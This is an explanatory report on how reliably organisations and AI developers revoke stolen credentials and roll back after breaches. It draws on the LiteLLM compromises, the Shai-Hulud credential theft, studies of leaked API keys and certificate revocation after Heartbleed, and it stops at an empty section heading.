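# How reliably AI developers can revoke access and roll back after a compromise

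## What it takes to withdraw access after a break-in

Revocation means disabling stolen passwords, keys and accounts after a security breach. Rollback means returning a program, a system or an AI model to an earlier version. Any company that runs software sometimes needs both. AI developers also have less common uses for them, because they give accounts and keys to AI agents (models that act through tools over many steps) and own trained models, which are files that anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run.

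A break-in at LiteLLM in October 2026 shows what a responder faces. LiteLLM is an open-source program through which developers call models from many companies. According to LiteLLM's later account, on October 21 its build pipeline (the automated system that tests, packages and publishes the software) built, signed and published a malicious version. The company noticed a little over an hour later. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the earlier events. An intruder had held owner-level access to the company's account on GitHub, where it stores its code, since October 10. The intruder added code to internal projects to extract the pipeline's secrets, and obtained the access tokens of two engineers and several internal systems this way. On those systems the intruder looked mainly for keys to AI companies' services.

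A developer in that position has to assume the loss of everything the pipeline could read. For an AI developer that may include:

- keys to the rented cloud computers on which it trains and runs models
- customers' API keys, which an intruder can use at the customers' expense
- an agent's tokens, which open whatever the agent could open
- the right to publish software under the developer's name
- a model file, if one of the stolen keys opens the storage where it sits

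Thieves search for all of this automatically. The malware family Shai-Hulud scans 469 locations for credentials, including pipeline tools, cloud settings and AI tool settings, according to The Hacker News' *Shai-Hulud's Reach Just Grew to 469 Credential Locations. Here's What That Means* (2026). LiteLLM's malicious release also collected credentials. It was downloaded about 49,000 times, according to the security company Wiz, cited in Martin's *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (2026). Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud logins to see which AI models they gave access to.

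This was LiteLLM's second compromise of the year. In its *Security Update* on the first, in March, LiteLLM said it suspected a link to an earlier breach of Trivy, a security scanner in its pipeline. Ofonagoro (2026), in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, puts the possible exposure from that episode at hundreds of thousands of pipelines. Cardiet (2026), in *The Credentials Were Rotated. They Still Worked*, points out that CloudSEK, a firm that published such figures, warned that they reconstruct exposure and do not prove theft.

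### Credentials, sessions and models

A credential is any secret that grants access when someone presents it, such as a password or the private key a company uses to sign its software. An API key is a string that lets a program use an online service and identifies the account to bill. A token is a credential that a service issues to a program or a session, often with an expiry time and limited permissions.

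Developers can often, but not always, withdraw access after a break-in. The GitHub token that LiteLLM's intruder stole belonged to the organisation's owner, and nobody had restricted its permissions. GitHub had also issued it after the owner passed a two-factor login, so it was exempt from the repeat checks that GitHub normally requires before sensitive changes.

A session is the period of access that follows a successful login. The service recognises the user by a session token, which can keep working after the user changes the password.

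Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. A model version is one fixed set of weights and settings that the developer serves to users. Unlike a key or any other credential, which works only while a server accepts it, weights can run on any machine that is large enough.

### Removing, rotating and revoking

Removing a leaked credential means taking it out of public view, for instance by deleting the file that contains it. Rotating a credential means issuing a new one and putting it into use. Revoking it means making the issuing service refuse it from then on. Only revocation stops an intruder who already has a copy from using it.

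*Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026), a study of working keys on public websites, counts removing a key from a page without revoking it as a partial repair, because cached and archived copies of the page survive. Under *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a specification for agents' access to tools, revocation must take effect at once at every point of access, whereas rotation should leave the old and new keys both valid for a while so that nothing breaks. Revoking access is also different from deleting an agent's identity. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends separate "suspended" and "retired" states for the identity, so that the record of what the agent did survives the loss of its access.

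A rotation is complete only once someone has revoked the old credential, and teams can easily miss that last step. The timeline below is invented, though its parts come from real cases.

| Day | What happens | Does the old key work? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A developer publishes a settings file with a key in it. A colleague notices and overwrites the file. | Yes |
| 1 | The team creates a new key and starts moving its programs to it. | Yes |
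| 2 | The last program switches over. Someone closes the ticket as "rotated". | Yes |
| 11 | The planned overlap ends, but nobody has scheduled the shut-off. | Yes |
| 136 | An intruder who copied the file on day 0 presents the key. | Yes |

The first and last rows are based on what happened at LiteLLM. On May 27 the company published the master key to its internal platform for running agents. Staff quickly overwrote the file and marked the key for revocation but, according to Jensen and Wang, did not revoke it. The intruder used the key 136 days later. The ten-day overlap comes from an example in *Graceful Rotation*, the manual for Akeyless' credential-management product, except that the product removes the old credentials automatically after ten days.

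Sometimes a company leaves the old credential working on purpose. On March 31, 2026, a poisoned version of Axios, a common programming library, ran in the workflow OpenAI uses to sign its Mac apps. OpenAI concluded in *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) that the signing certificate had probably not leaked, but treated it as stolen anyway. By April 10 it had a new certificate and new builds. It planned to fully revoke the old certificate on May 8, because revoking it could make macOS block new downloads and first launches of apps that users had not yet updated. The delay was defensible because OpenAI had arranged with Apple to stop notarising (pre-approving) new software under the old certificate, so macOS would by default have blocked a forged app. There is usually no similar second check to stop someone from using a stolen API key.

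Outsiders can't tell whether a key has been revoked until someone tries it. Cardiet, who works for the security vendor Vectra AI, describes a case in which an organisation told the researcher Kevin Beaumont that it had rotated everything in a stolen archive. Its disclosure policy allowed testing, so he tried the credentials, and they still worked. This is a single case at an unnamed organisation, so it can't be used to estimate how often revocation fails.

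### Six conditions

For a withdrawal to succeed, all of the following have to hold.

1. Someone notices the loss. When Demir and colleagues emailed the owners of exposed keys, 53 acknowledged the message, and 39 of those had not known about the exposure.
2. The credential is on the list. Responders call this list the inventory, and it has to cover every credential and account that the intruder could have reached. Trivy's maker revoked the credentials it knew about and missed at least one that still worked.
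3. Someone orders the revocation and sees it through. This is where LiteLLM failed in May. Agents make the decision harder, because there are more occasions for it than a member of staff leaving: *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists a changed prompt, a removed tool and poisoned memory among the triggers.
4. Every server enforces the order. A large service checks credentials in many places, and some of them may hear of a revocation late. *Agent Control Protocol* (2026), another specification for agents, concedes that tokens issued during a compromise stay valid until the system doing the checking has seen the revocation.
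5. Derived access ends as well. Derived access means the sessions, tokens, accounts and queued jobs that someone created with the credential.
6. The intruder does not get the replacement too.

LiteLLM's case also shows why the fifth condition is separate from the fourth. Even if the company had revoked its master key on October 11 and every server had applied the change within a second, the intruder would still have held the GitHub token taken the day before. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) describes the general problem that a token may have created another token, started a long-lasting job, or approved the first half of an operation whose second half no longer checks the token. Revoking the original token leaves these other paths open. Revocation is harder when agents can narrow a token's permissions and pass it on without contacting the issuer, and *Identity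 Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls it "largely unsolved" in such systems.

The sixth condition depends on more than luck, because an intruder who keeps one working account may be able to read the new secrets as the team creates them. CloudSEK inferred this about the Trivy breach. OpenAI had a milder version of the problem. In May 2026, malware from a different attack reached two employees' devices and the code repositories that held OpenAI's signing certificates. *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) announced that OpenAI would replace its certificates again and revoke the old Mac certificate on June 12. The version numbers in OpenAI's two notices suggest that the certificate it retired in June was the one it had issued in April to replace an earlier one. OpenAI found no misuse of either certificate.

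Withdrawal succeeds only if all six conditions hold, so it can fail often even when each condition is likely to be met. If each had a 90% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the whole withdrawal would succeed about 53% of the time (0.9⁶). The 90% figure is made up, but the same multiplication applies to any probabilities.

Studies measure parts of this process. Demir and colleagues found exposed keys on web pages and warned the owners, and these emails met the first two conditions. They re-scanned the pages daily and made one harmless test call per key. About half of the exposed keys disappeared from the pages within two weeks, and about a quarter stopped working. These results mostly measure the third condition, among owners whom a stranger had alerted. A single test call cannot detect a session that someone opened earlier, or a server elsewhere that has not yet registered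 the revocation.

*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) simulates what happens after an authority has revoked an agent's credential, which concerns the fourth condition. Beaumont tested the end state directly, for one organisation. Company notices such as OpenAI's mostly report which revocation orders the company gave. A service could enforce 99.9% of revocation orders within a second even if three quarters of its customers with leaked keys never gave one.

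### How much use an intruder gets

One part of the damage has a simple upper limit. Call the highest request rate that the service allows for a credential *r*. Call the revocation window *W*: the time between the order to revoke and the last request that any server accepts with the credential. Then

uses after the order ≤ *r* × *W*.

*The Bureaucracy of Speed* gives a similar formula for credentials that expire without being revoked. The number of unauthorised operations is the agent's speed multiplied by the credential's lifetime.

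Suppose an API key is limited to 600 requests a minute, and a revocation takes five minutes to reach the service's slowest server. An intruder can make at most 600 × 5 = 3,000 requests after the order to revoke. If the intruder copied the key ten days (14,400 minutes) before anyone noticed, they could have made up to 8.64 million requests before the order. Cutting the revocation delay from five minutes to one would prevent at most 2,400 requests, while noticing the theft a day sooner would prevent up to 864,000. Revocation does not undo what the intruder has already done. *Agent Control Protocol* calls the whole interval from compromise to revocation irrecoverable, since the protocol cannot undo completed actions.

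The limit holds only if the service enforces the ceiling for each key and the intruder does not use the window to create more credentials, each with its own rate and window. It also applies only to the number of requests, regardless of what they do. Taking the owner's token from LiteLLM's agent platform probably required very few requests.

For fast agents, *Identity Management for Agentic AI* suggests limiting how many operations a credential allows as well as how long it lasts. In the example above, if the credential allows 500 operations, the intruder gets at most 500, however late the order to revoke it comes. But a busy legitimate agent will also use up its 500 operations and need a new credential, and the developer then has to secure that renewal too.

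### What the developer still controls

The developer's power to withdraw something depends largely on who operates the machine that has to refuse it.

An AI developer has the most control over keys it issued for its own service. Its servers check every request, so it can refuse a key, end the sessions opened with that key, and watch for further attempts to use it. *OpenPort Protocol* requires a log entry for each refused attempt, which gives the responder some evidence that the revocation took effect. Customers' programs that rely on the key stop working until the customers install a new one.

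A developer can ask for its keys to another company's service to be revoked, but the company that issued them carries out the revocation, at its own speed. On October 30, 2026, the hosting platform Northflank told customers to assume that intruders had decrypted all the settings and secrets stored with their programs. Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Tells Customers to Rotate All Secrets After Breach* (2026) reports that users had already seen unauthorised use of their AI API keys. Northflank had stored those keys but not issued them, so it told customers to revoke them with the companies that issued them and to check their bills.

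Hosted models rank below keys. They would rank first if switching off were all that mattered, because the developer runs the servers and can stop them. But users generally need a model in its place, so the developer has to return to a known-good version, meaning an earlier one that there is evidence to believe the attacker did not touch, and it may not have that evidence. A rollback also leaves in place the code and text that the suspect version has already produced for customers.

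Access is hardest to withdraw once outsiders have the model weights, because they can run the model without the developer's servers. Leaked files can stay in circulation for months. Amir (2026) reported in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* that someone was selling code in September 2026 that looked a lot like code leaked from the French AI company Mistral in May. Although this was source code, a model file would be just as easy to copy and resell four months later.

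## How often leaked keys are actually revoked

Nobody has published a revocation rate for keys stolen from AI developers. Researchers have mainly studied keys that companies and programmers accidentally made public. Even when researchers warned the owners, more than half of those keys still worked five or six months later. Revocation rates were higher after one large, well-publicised theft, but only for some kinds of credential.

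### What owners do after a warning

Demir and colleagues ran the largest study of owners who were warned that their keys had leaked. They used a September 2025 archive of landing pages from about 10 million websites, loaded by an automated browser. They searched it with a program called TruffleHog for text that matched the format of keys to 14 services, including Amazon's cloud (AWS), OpenAI, GitHub and the payment company Stripe. They then tested the matches and found 1,748 working keys, which had been public for an average of 12 months.

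The researchers had trouble finding people to warn. They sent 9,746 emails, some to contacts that sites had published for security reports and the rest to generic addresses such as security@ and info@, but 58% of the emails bounced. After searching by hand for contacts at banks, hospitals and government bodies, they reached 1,729 of the 2,435 organisations on their list. In each email, they identified the page, gave the first few characters of the key, and recommended both removing and revoking it. They sent a reminder a week later.

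On the day of the first emails, 1,175 keys passed the test. Two weeks later, 865 still passed, a fall of 26%. By day 172 the number had fallen to 660, so 44% of the keys had stopped working.

Removal went faster but did not last. The number of keys on the pages fell from 1,405 to 706 in two weeks, then rose to 1,019 by day 172. The researchers think the sites mostly re-exposed the keys by accident, which can happen when a site's build software publishes the same settings again with the next update. A key that reappears does no harm if its owner has already revoked it.

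Revocation rates varied widely between services. Owners revoked 55% of AWS keys (122) in the first two weeks, which was almost 40% of all revocations in the study. The combined rate for the other services works out at about 20%. Owners revoked only one Telegram key and one Bitly key, although the original scan had found 186 and 57. Some of the difference may be because some services disable leaked keys automatically.

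OpenAI keys disappeared from the pages faster than any others, falling from 153 to 44 in two weeks. But sites more often removed keys without revoking them when the keys were for OpenAI, GitHub, Mailchimp, Slack or Telegram.

Sites ranked between 50,000 and 500,000 by popularity revoked keys significantly more often than either more popular or less popular sites. Demir and colleagues suggest that large sites use the same key in more places, which makes it harder to replace, while small sites lack the staff or the skills. If they are right about the large sites, a well-known AI developer can't assume that its size will help it revoke keys.

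The study had no control group of owners who received no warning, so it can't show directly how many of the revocations the emails caused. Three services (Alibaba, RazorPay and Twilio) blocked the researchers' tests. Those services accounted for 262 of the original 1,748 keys, which is probably one reason the revocation count starts at only 1,175. If a service started blocking tests partway through, its keys would have looked revoked when they were not.

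A smaller study, *The File That Contained the Keys Has Been Removed* (El Yadmani, Gadyatskaya and Zhauniarovich, 2025), reached almost the same figure with a different method. The researchers searched cloud storage folders that their owners had left open to the public, found 215 working credentials and identified the owners of 160. They worked with CSIRT.global, a Dutch volunteer group that reports security problems, and tried to reach technical staff directly instead of using generic addresses. They then monitored the credentials for five months in 2024.

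Their headline figure of 59% of leaks fixed includes 25 cases in which the owner restricted access to the file but left the credential working. Owners revoked 70 of the 160 credentials, or 44%, and did nothing about 65. The close match with Demir and colleagues' result is partly luck, but two teams that used different keys and different ways of contacting people both found that most keys still worked after about half a year of attention.

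Owners who acted often did so quickly. They dealt with 26 of the 160 leaks in less than a day and another 28 the day after, but the credentials had already been public for at least three months.

One government body restricted access to its file the day after the warning. Six days later the file was public again, perhaps because an automated system had published it with the old permissions. After the researchers reported it a second time, the government body restricted the file again but still did not revoke the credentials, which gave access to 230 storage folders.

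### What happens over several years

GitGuardian, a company that sells software for finding leaked credentials, has tracked them the longest. It scans new public code on GitHub, tests the credentials it finds where it can, and retests some later. According to its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), just over 64% of the credentials it confirmed as working in 2022 still worked in January 2026, down from nearly 70% a year earlier.

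GitGuardian also reports that 66% of the credentials it found working in 2023 still worked when retested, as did 70% of those from 2024 and 77% of those from 2025. The company does not say how many credentials it retested or how many belonged to each service.

Owners who don't revoke a leaked key early seem unlikely to do so later. The 2025 credentials had been public for about a year at most, and 23% of them had already stopped working. The 2022 credentials had been public for three years longer, but the share that had stopped working was only 13 percentage points higher. Similarly, the two tests of the 2022 group found that only about one in twelve of the credentials that still worked in January 2025 stopped working over the following year.

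Truffle Security, the company behind TruffleHog, also sells secret detection. Leon's *74% of publicly leaked keys are never revoked* reports that the company followed 10,000 working credentials for 31 days after they appeared on GitHub in September and October 2023, and that 74% still worked at the end. The data stop after a month, so they can't show that those keys were never revoked, as the title claims. Most revocations came within the first three days, which supports the idea that owners act early or not at all.

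Older academic work covers how common leaks are more than what owners do next. *What Challenges Do Developers Face About Checked-in Secrets in Software Artifacts?* (Basak, Neil and colleagues, 2023) reports that in 2019 Meli, McNiece and Reaves found over 200,000 API keys in a 13% snapshot of GitHub's public code. That figure counts leaks and can't be used as a revocation rate.

GitGuardian and Truffle Security both have a commercial interest in alarming results, but the academic studies' figures are in the same range, which makes the companies' figures somewhat more credible.

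| Study | Credentials followed | Did owners get a warning? | Time | Still working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leon | 10,000 newly posted on GitHub in 2023 | Not stated | 31 days | 74% |
| Demir and colleagues | 1,175 on public web pages | Yes, mostly at generic addresses | 14 days | 74% |
| Demir and colleagues | The same 1,175 | Yes, with one reminder | 172 days | 56% |
| El Yadmani and colleagues | 160 in open cloud storage | Yes, at researched contacts | 5 months | 56% |
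| GitGuardian | Found working on GitHub in 2025, number not given | Some, by automatic email | Up to about 1 year | 77% |
| GitGuardian | Found working on GitHub in 2022, number not given | Probably some, by automatic email | 3 to 4 years | 64% |

### Why the figures differ

All these studies count only credentials that worked at the start, so they leave out every key that its owner had already revoked. Demir and colleagues found 1,037 strings in the format of an OpenAI key, but only 181 worked. They say the others were well-formed keys that someone had already revoked or replaced. If so, more than 80% of the OpenAI keys on those pages had stopped working before the study began.

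Dead keys also accumulate online, because nobody has a reason to delete them and they can stay on a page for years, so we can't conclude that owners revoke 80% of leaked OpenAI keys. To get a true rate, researchers would have to follow every key from the moment it leaked. Leon's study comes closest. It began when the keys appeared on GitHub, so it included many of the owners who noticed their mistake within days.

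Demir and colleagues started with keys that had been public for a year on average. Their owners had either not noticed the leak or had decided to accept it. The two studies' matching 74% figures therefore describe quite different situations.

The warning emails seem to have caused most of the revocations. Within two weeks, 310 of the 1,175 keys had stopped working. Before the emails, about 10% of exposed keys disappeared from web pages per month. If owners had revoked keys at the same rate, about 55 would have stopped working in two weeks. At the much slower rate in GitGuardian's 2022 group, about four would have. The comparison is rough because old code on GitHub and live websites have different owners.

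Some owners of the leaked credentials in GitGuardian's data were also warned. The company automatically emails the person who posted a credential. In 2025, it found 28.65 million new credentials and sent 2.5 million of these alerts. One email may cover several credentials, and GitGuardian does not give a separate survival rate for credentials whose owners were alerted.

Many of the surviving keys on GitHub may belong to projects that nobody maintains. According to GitGuardian, 54% of the developers who were active in public on GitHub in 2025 made their first contribution that year. A student who posts a key with a course project may never look at the account again. The key is still dangerous if it gives access to an account linked to a payment card or someone's data.

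GitGuardian estimates that about 10% of working credentials are low-impact, for example because they open only a test system. This explains only a small part of why so many leaked keys still work. Even if every low-impact key in the 2022 group were still working, 54% of the original group would be both working and worth revoking.

The studies also miss any credential that software can't test automatically, which GitGuardian says is true of 46% of the critical credentials it finds. Typical examples are passwords to a company's internal systems and private keys with no public service to check them against. An AI developer would have plenty of both, and nobody knows whether companies revoke them more or less reliably than ordinary API keys.

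Finally, a key can stop working without its owner revoking it, because the account closed, the key expired, or the issuer disabled it. Outside observers can't distinguish these cases from revocation by the owner, so the table overstates how often owners acted. In all of these cases, though, a thief can no longer use the key.

### Why owners leave keys working

Researchers have far more data on what owners do than on why they do it. Demir and colleagues received explanations from 40 owners, but most were about how the key had leaked. The best-documented reason for leaving a key in place is that the owner thought it was harmless. In five replies, owners described the key as safe to make public, and in four they said it could only read data.

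One company defended exposing its AWS key, which it had deliberately put on its website so that visitors' browsers could send data. The key could only add records to a single data stream. The company accepted that someone might submit junk or run up costs, and it had plans for dealing with both. It thought that running an extra server to sign each request would cost more than it was worth.

Other owners were wrong about what their keys could do. A developer of firmware for radio transmitters, which manufacturers use in drones and toys, first told the researchers that an exposed GitHub key could only read public code. The developer then checked, found that the key gave full access, and revoked it. Together, the 119 working GitHub keys in the study gave access to 4,270 private code repositories, with permission to change all of them. An owner's belief that a key is harmless is therefore weak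 evidence unless the owner has recently checked its permissions.

Researchers and vendors most often say that owners leave leaked keys active because they fear breaking something. GitGuardian points out that one credential may sit in build systems, several code repositories and the settings of outside suppliers, so replacing it rarely takes just one step. It says many teams choose to "do nothing" because that breaks nothing. El Yadmani and colleagues give a similar explanation for owners who hid a file but left its credentials working. This is plausible and fits the low revocation rate among the most popular websites, but neither source quotes an owner who said it. OpenAI's delay in revoking its Mac signing certificate is better evidence, because the company itself gave the risk to users' apps as the reason.

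Many owners also act as if deleting the key from GitHub were enough. In Leon's study, more than half of the keys that developers had taken down still worked. Git, the system that most programmers use to track changes, keeps earlier versions of every file, so a deleted key remains in the older ones. A developer can rewrite the history to remove the key, but copies that other people have already made will still contain it.

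In *Pushed by Accident* (2023), Krause, Klemmer and colleagues asked 109 developers how they had dealt with a leaked credential or would deal with one. Only 59, just over half, mentioned renewing or revoking it. Nineteen mentioned cleaning the history, and 12 mentioned removing the credential from the current code. Respondents could give several answers, and someone who left out revocation might still do it in practice.

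The same researchers interviewed 14 developers who had been through a leak. Ten had revoked or replaced the credential and three had done neither. Because the developers had volunteered to talk about their own mistakes, the true share who revoke may well be lower. The interviews also revealed repeated misunderstandings about how Git works.

Developers' questions to each other show a similar interest in deletion. Basak and colleagues collected 779 questions about credentials in code, posted on three programming and security forums from 2008 to 2021. One of the four most common topics was how to remove a credential from a project's history. About 46% of the questions on that topic had no answer accepted by the asker.

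Sometimes it is unclear who should revoke a leaked key. El Yadmani and colleagues could not identify the owners of 50 of the 215 credentials in their study, so they reported them to the cloud companies. Only Amazon replied, and it said that fixing such problems was the customer's responsibility. One owner who replied to Demir and colleagues blamed a developer who had since left, saying that the current site began as a copy of that person's code, which included the exposed credentials.

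Some owners know about a leak but have not fixed it. About 14 of the replies to Demir and colleagues came from people who already knew that the key was exposed. One said that the issue "regrettably remained unaddressed". Five developers interviewed by Krause and colleagues called the clean-up cumbersome, and four complained about having to follow a complicated incident procedure for the first time. Three found it hard to work out what the leak might have caused.

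Fear of blame may make revocation less likely. One survey respondent described a project leader who dismissed the whole team after a leak because he suspected that one member was involved. Krause and colleagues warn that such reactions discourage people from reporting leaks. A developer who deletes the file without reporting the leak can easily leave the key working.

### After a known theft

An AI company responding to a break-in would avoid several of these obstacles. It knows about the theft, has staff whose job is to respond, and can usually work out who owns each credential. It also has a much stronger reason to act than someone who gets an unexpected email from a university. But it may have to replace hundreds of credentials at once, many of them in systems that customers depend on. On balance, its revocation rate should be higher than the 44% in the warning studies, though no study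 has measured this.

The closest study of AI companies, the security vendor Wiz's *Exposure Report*, mainly covers exposure. Wiz searched GitHub, including deleted copies of code and the personal accounts of staff, for credentials belonging to the companies on a Forbes list of 50 leading private AI companies. Of the companies with a presence on GitHub, 65% had leaked credentials that Wiz could verify. One token gave access to about 1,000 private models. Almost half of Wiz's warnings did not reach the company or got no reply, but LangChain and ElevenLabs fixed their leaks promptly. Wiz does not say what share of the credentials the companies revoked.

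The best evidence on a known theft comes from Shai-Hulud 2.0, a version of the credential-stealing malware that spread in November 2025. It took credentials from more than 12,000 machines and posted them in public repositories on GitHub. The victims included over a third of the 100 largest US companies on the Fortune list. Wiz's *Snipping the Long Tail of Shai-Hulud 2.0* gives the position on December 28, about five weeks after the peak of the outbreak:

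- More than 95% of the GitHub tokens no longer worked.
- More than 90% of the tokens for npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, no longer worked.
- About half of the cloud credentials no longer worked, and hundreds of long-lived keys still did.
- For AI services, Wiz calls the revocation rate "low" without giving a percentage. More than 200 keys to OpenAI and Google's Gemini still worked.

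Wiz found that even among the npm tokens, more than 60% were still valid on December 1, a week after the peak, according to IBTimes UK's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Credential Leak Hits Zapier, PostHog and Postman*.

Wiz gives the platforms part of the credit for the high revocation rates of GitHub and npm tokens, because they could revoke tokens themselves, so the rates don't show that the victims were thorough. Some tokens also expire on their own. Security Boulevard's *Shai-Hulud* (2025) reports that the credentials stolen in the first Shai-Hulud outbreak, in September 2025, included 139 temporary GitHub tokens that stopped working as soon as the automated job ended. Most of the other credentials had also stopped working by the time of the report, but 37 still worked, mainly GitHub tokens.

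For an AI developer, the figure of about 50% for cloud credentials is probably the more useful one, because these are the keys to the computers on which it trains and runs its models. The Shai-Hulud malware published what it stole, so victims, platforms and security companies could all see which credentials needed revoking. The share revoked may be lower when an intruder keeps the stolen keys private.

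Whether a leaked key's certificate is revoked can depend heavily on who does the revoking. In a study, GitGuardian and Google matched leaked private keys to the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, and sent more than 4,000 emails to 600 organisations. Fewer than 10% responded. The researchers then contacted the authorities that had issued the certificates, and all the affected certificates were eventually revoked, according to GitGuardian.

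Even a revocation rate of 95% can leave a company exposed, because it measures the share of credentials revoked rather than the share of break-ins fully contained. Suppose an intruder steals 20 tokens from each of many companies, and each token independently has a 95% chance of being revoked. Only 36% of the companies would then revoke all 20 (0.95²⁰). In practice, failures probably cluster, since a careless company is likely to miss several tokens at once. In the most extreme case, 95% of companies would revoke every token and 5% would revoke none. The same rate per token could therefore leave anywhere from about a third to nearly all of the companies safe, and Wiz's figures don't show where in that range the victims fell.

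One of those victims was Trust Wallet, which makes software for storing cryptocurrency. The credentials stolen in November included a GitHub token with administrator rights over the company's code and the login details for publishing its browser extension in Google's Chrome store. On December 25 the company reported that a malicious update to the extension had led to thefts of about $7 million. It later said it had "high confidence" that the incident was likely related to the November attack.

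## What mass certificate replacement shows

Web certificates offer a cleaner test than the studies of leaked keys, in which owners learned of their leaks at different times, if at all. On one day in April 2014, the operators of up to 17% of secure web servers learned that they should replace their certificates. Websites show their certificates to every visitor, so researchers could see who replaced them.

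A web certificate is a file that ties a website's name to a public key. Organisations called certificate authorities, such as DigiCert and Let's Encrypt, sign and issue certificates after checking that the applicant controls the site's domain. The site keeps a matching private key secret and uses it to prove its identity to browsers. Someone who steals the private key can impersonate the site to any visitor whose traffic they can intercept. Patching the server doesn't stop this, because the thief still has the key and browsers will accept the old certificate until it expires or the authority revokes it. After patching, the owner still has to create a new private key, get a new certificate for it, and have the authority revoke the old certificate.

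### The Heartbleed test

Heartbleed was a bug in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. It let anyone on the internet read parts of a server's memory, which could include the private key, and OpenSSL did not log the requests used to do this. The bug had been in OpenSSL for two years when it became public on April 7, 2014. Owners of vulnerable servers could not rule out that their keys had been stolen, so they had to treat them as compromised.

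*Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, by Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues, examines 628,692 valid certificates belonging to the million most popular domains, collected from roughly weekly internet scans between October 2013 and April 2014.

The researchers ran their own scan three weeks after the announcement, when most owners had already patched their servers, so they had to infer which servers had once been vulnerable. They looked for servers that supported Heartbeat, the optional OpenSSL feature that contained the bug, but not Max Fragment Length, which no version of OpenSSL supported. Such a server had probably run a vulnerable version of OpenSSL, because the only other server software likely to offer Heartbeat supported both features. The method correctly flagged 98% of the servers that another team had confirmed as vulnerable on April 9, but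 it would also have wrongly flagged any server that had moved straight from an old, safe version to the patched one.

The researchers counted a certificate as reissued if most of its servers stopped showing it, a new one for the same name appeared within ten days, and at least one server switched from the old certificate to the new one. To identify revoked certificates, they downloaded the certificate authorities' published revocation lists on May 6.

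"Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed" identified 107,712 vulnerable certificates. Three weeks after the Heartbleed bug was announced, owners had not reissued 73.3% of them, and more than 87% were still unrevoked. The rates were only slightly better for certificates whose issuer had checked the owner's identity more thoroughly.

The researchers fitted a curve to the share of certificates still unrevoked *x* days after the announcement:

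unrevoked share ≈ 0.830 + 0.179 × e^(−0.073*x*)

The second term halves about every nine and a half days, while the first never shrinks. If the trend had continued, about 83% of the certificates would have stayed valid until they expired. Owners of keys leaked on GitHub also seem to act early or not at all.

Zhang and colleagues identified 36,781 certificates that owners had apparently replaced because of Heartbleed, but 60% of the old ones were still unrevoked. A fifth of those unrevoked certificates would stay valid for at least two more years unless someone revoked them later.

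Revocations also dropped on each of the three weekends after the announcement. The authorities had updated 95% of their lists within the previous day, so they were not publishing them too slowly. The researchers conclude that people caused the delays, but the data can't distinguish between owners who had not reported their keys and staff at the authorities who had not processed the reports.

After Heartbleed, more popular sites were much more likely to reissue their certificates and slightly more likely to revoke the old ones. For leaked API keys, however, Demir and colleagues found that the most popular sites did worse than mid-ranked ones. Heartbleed's publicity may explain some of the difference, because security staff at a large company could hardly have missed it.

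Nobody knows how many private keys thieves took. The 87% figure is therefore the share of certificates whose owners did not take a recommended precaution, and most of those certificates may never have been in danger. Owners with proof of a theft would probably have taken the precaution more often.

### New certificates with old keys

The internet monitoring company Netcraft also tracked what affected websites did after Heartbleed. Its categories add up to 99% because of rounding.

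| What the site did | Share of affected sites |
|---|---|
| New key, new certificate, old certificate revoked | 14% |
| New key and certificate, old certificate not revoked | 21% |
| New certificate with the old key, old certificate revoked | 5% |
| New certificate with the old key, old certificate not revoked | 2% |
| Nothing | 57% |

The 14% is slightly generous, because it includes sites whose old certificates expired soon after the announcement.

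Sites that revoked the old certificate but kept the key gained no protection, because a thief with the old private key could use it with the new certificate, which is public. Netcraft counted more than 30,000 such certificates. A certificate authority revoked a Quebec government insurer's certificate, giving "keyCompromise" as the official reason, and then signed a new certificate for the same key. Netcraft pointed out that authorities could prevent this by automatically rejecting any key from a revoked certificate.

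About one in six sites that replaced a certificate reused the key, according to Netcraft. Zhang and colleagues put the share at only 4.1% of Heartbleed replacements, perhaps because they counted certificates on popular domains. They also found that up to 53% of new certificates in ordinary renewals used the old key, partly because administrators sent the certificate authority the same request file as before. Some owners probably followed their usual renewal routine after Heartbleed, when they needed a new key.

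### Revoked certificates that browsers accept

Revoking a certificate protects visitors only if their browsers check for revocation. According to *Certificate revocation* (Mutton, 2014), a browser at the time of Heartbleed could ask the certificate authority about a certificate during the visit or consult a list it had downloaded earlier. If the authority did not answer, every major browser accepted the certificate by default, a policy known as soft-fail.

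This policy gives little protection against a thief with a stolen key. To use the key, the thief has to intercept the visitor's traffic, and anyone who can do that can usually also block the query to the authority. But browser makers had practical reasons for the policy. A hotel's Wi-Fi payment page may need a secure connection before the guest can reach the authority's server, and a stricter policy would make many sites unreachable during an outage at an authority.

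*Managed TLS Under Migration* (2025) reports that most browsers still soft-fail on these live queries and calls revocation "rarely effective in practice". But according to Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025), desktop Firefox from version 137 onwards downloads a compressed list of all revoked certificates that appear in public logs and updates it every 12 hours, using an average of 300 kB a day. Firefox checks the list on the user's computer, so an attacker has no query to block, although one who controlled the connection for long enough could presumably block the updates.

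Chrome does much less. Chromium's *CRLSets* says that the browser generally makes no live queries and relies on a list of only some revocations. Mozilla counted about 35,000 entries on a recent list, roughly 1% of the four million revoked certificates. That percentage makes Chrome look worse than it is, because many revocations have nothing to do with security and Chrome's list is mainly for emergencies. Still, Google does not publish how it chooses the entries, so a site owner who revokes a stolen certificate can't assume that Chrome will reject it.

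Identifying which revoked certificates are dangerous is also difficult. Mozilla says that about half of all revocations have no stated reason, and that the reasons given are often ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues found that only about 1% of the revocations they linked to the Heartbleed bug were labelled "key compromise". A browser that blocked only certificates with that label would have accepted nearly all of these revoked certificates.

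Strict checking puts the browser that adopts it at a disadvantage. In *Implement "less strict" OCSP revocation setting*, a proposal on Mozilla's bug tracker, dveditz complained that sites with certificates revoked for minor technical reasons regularly looked broken in Firefox but worked in Chrome, and proposed that Firefox block only the more serious cases. Mozilla has since decided to check every revocation.

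### When the issuer forces the change

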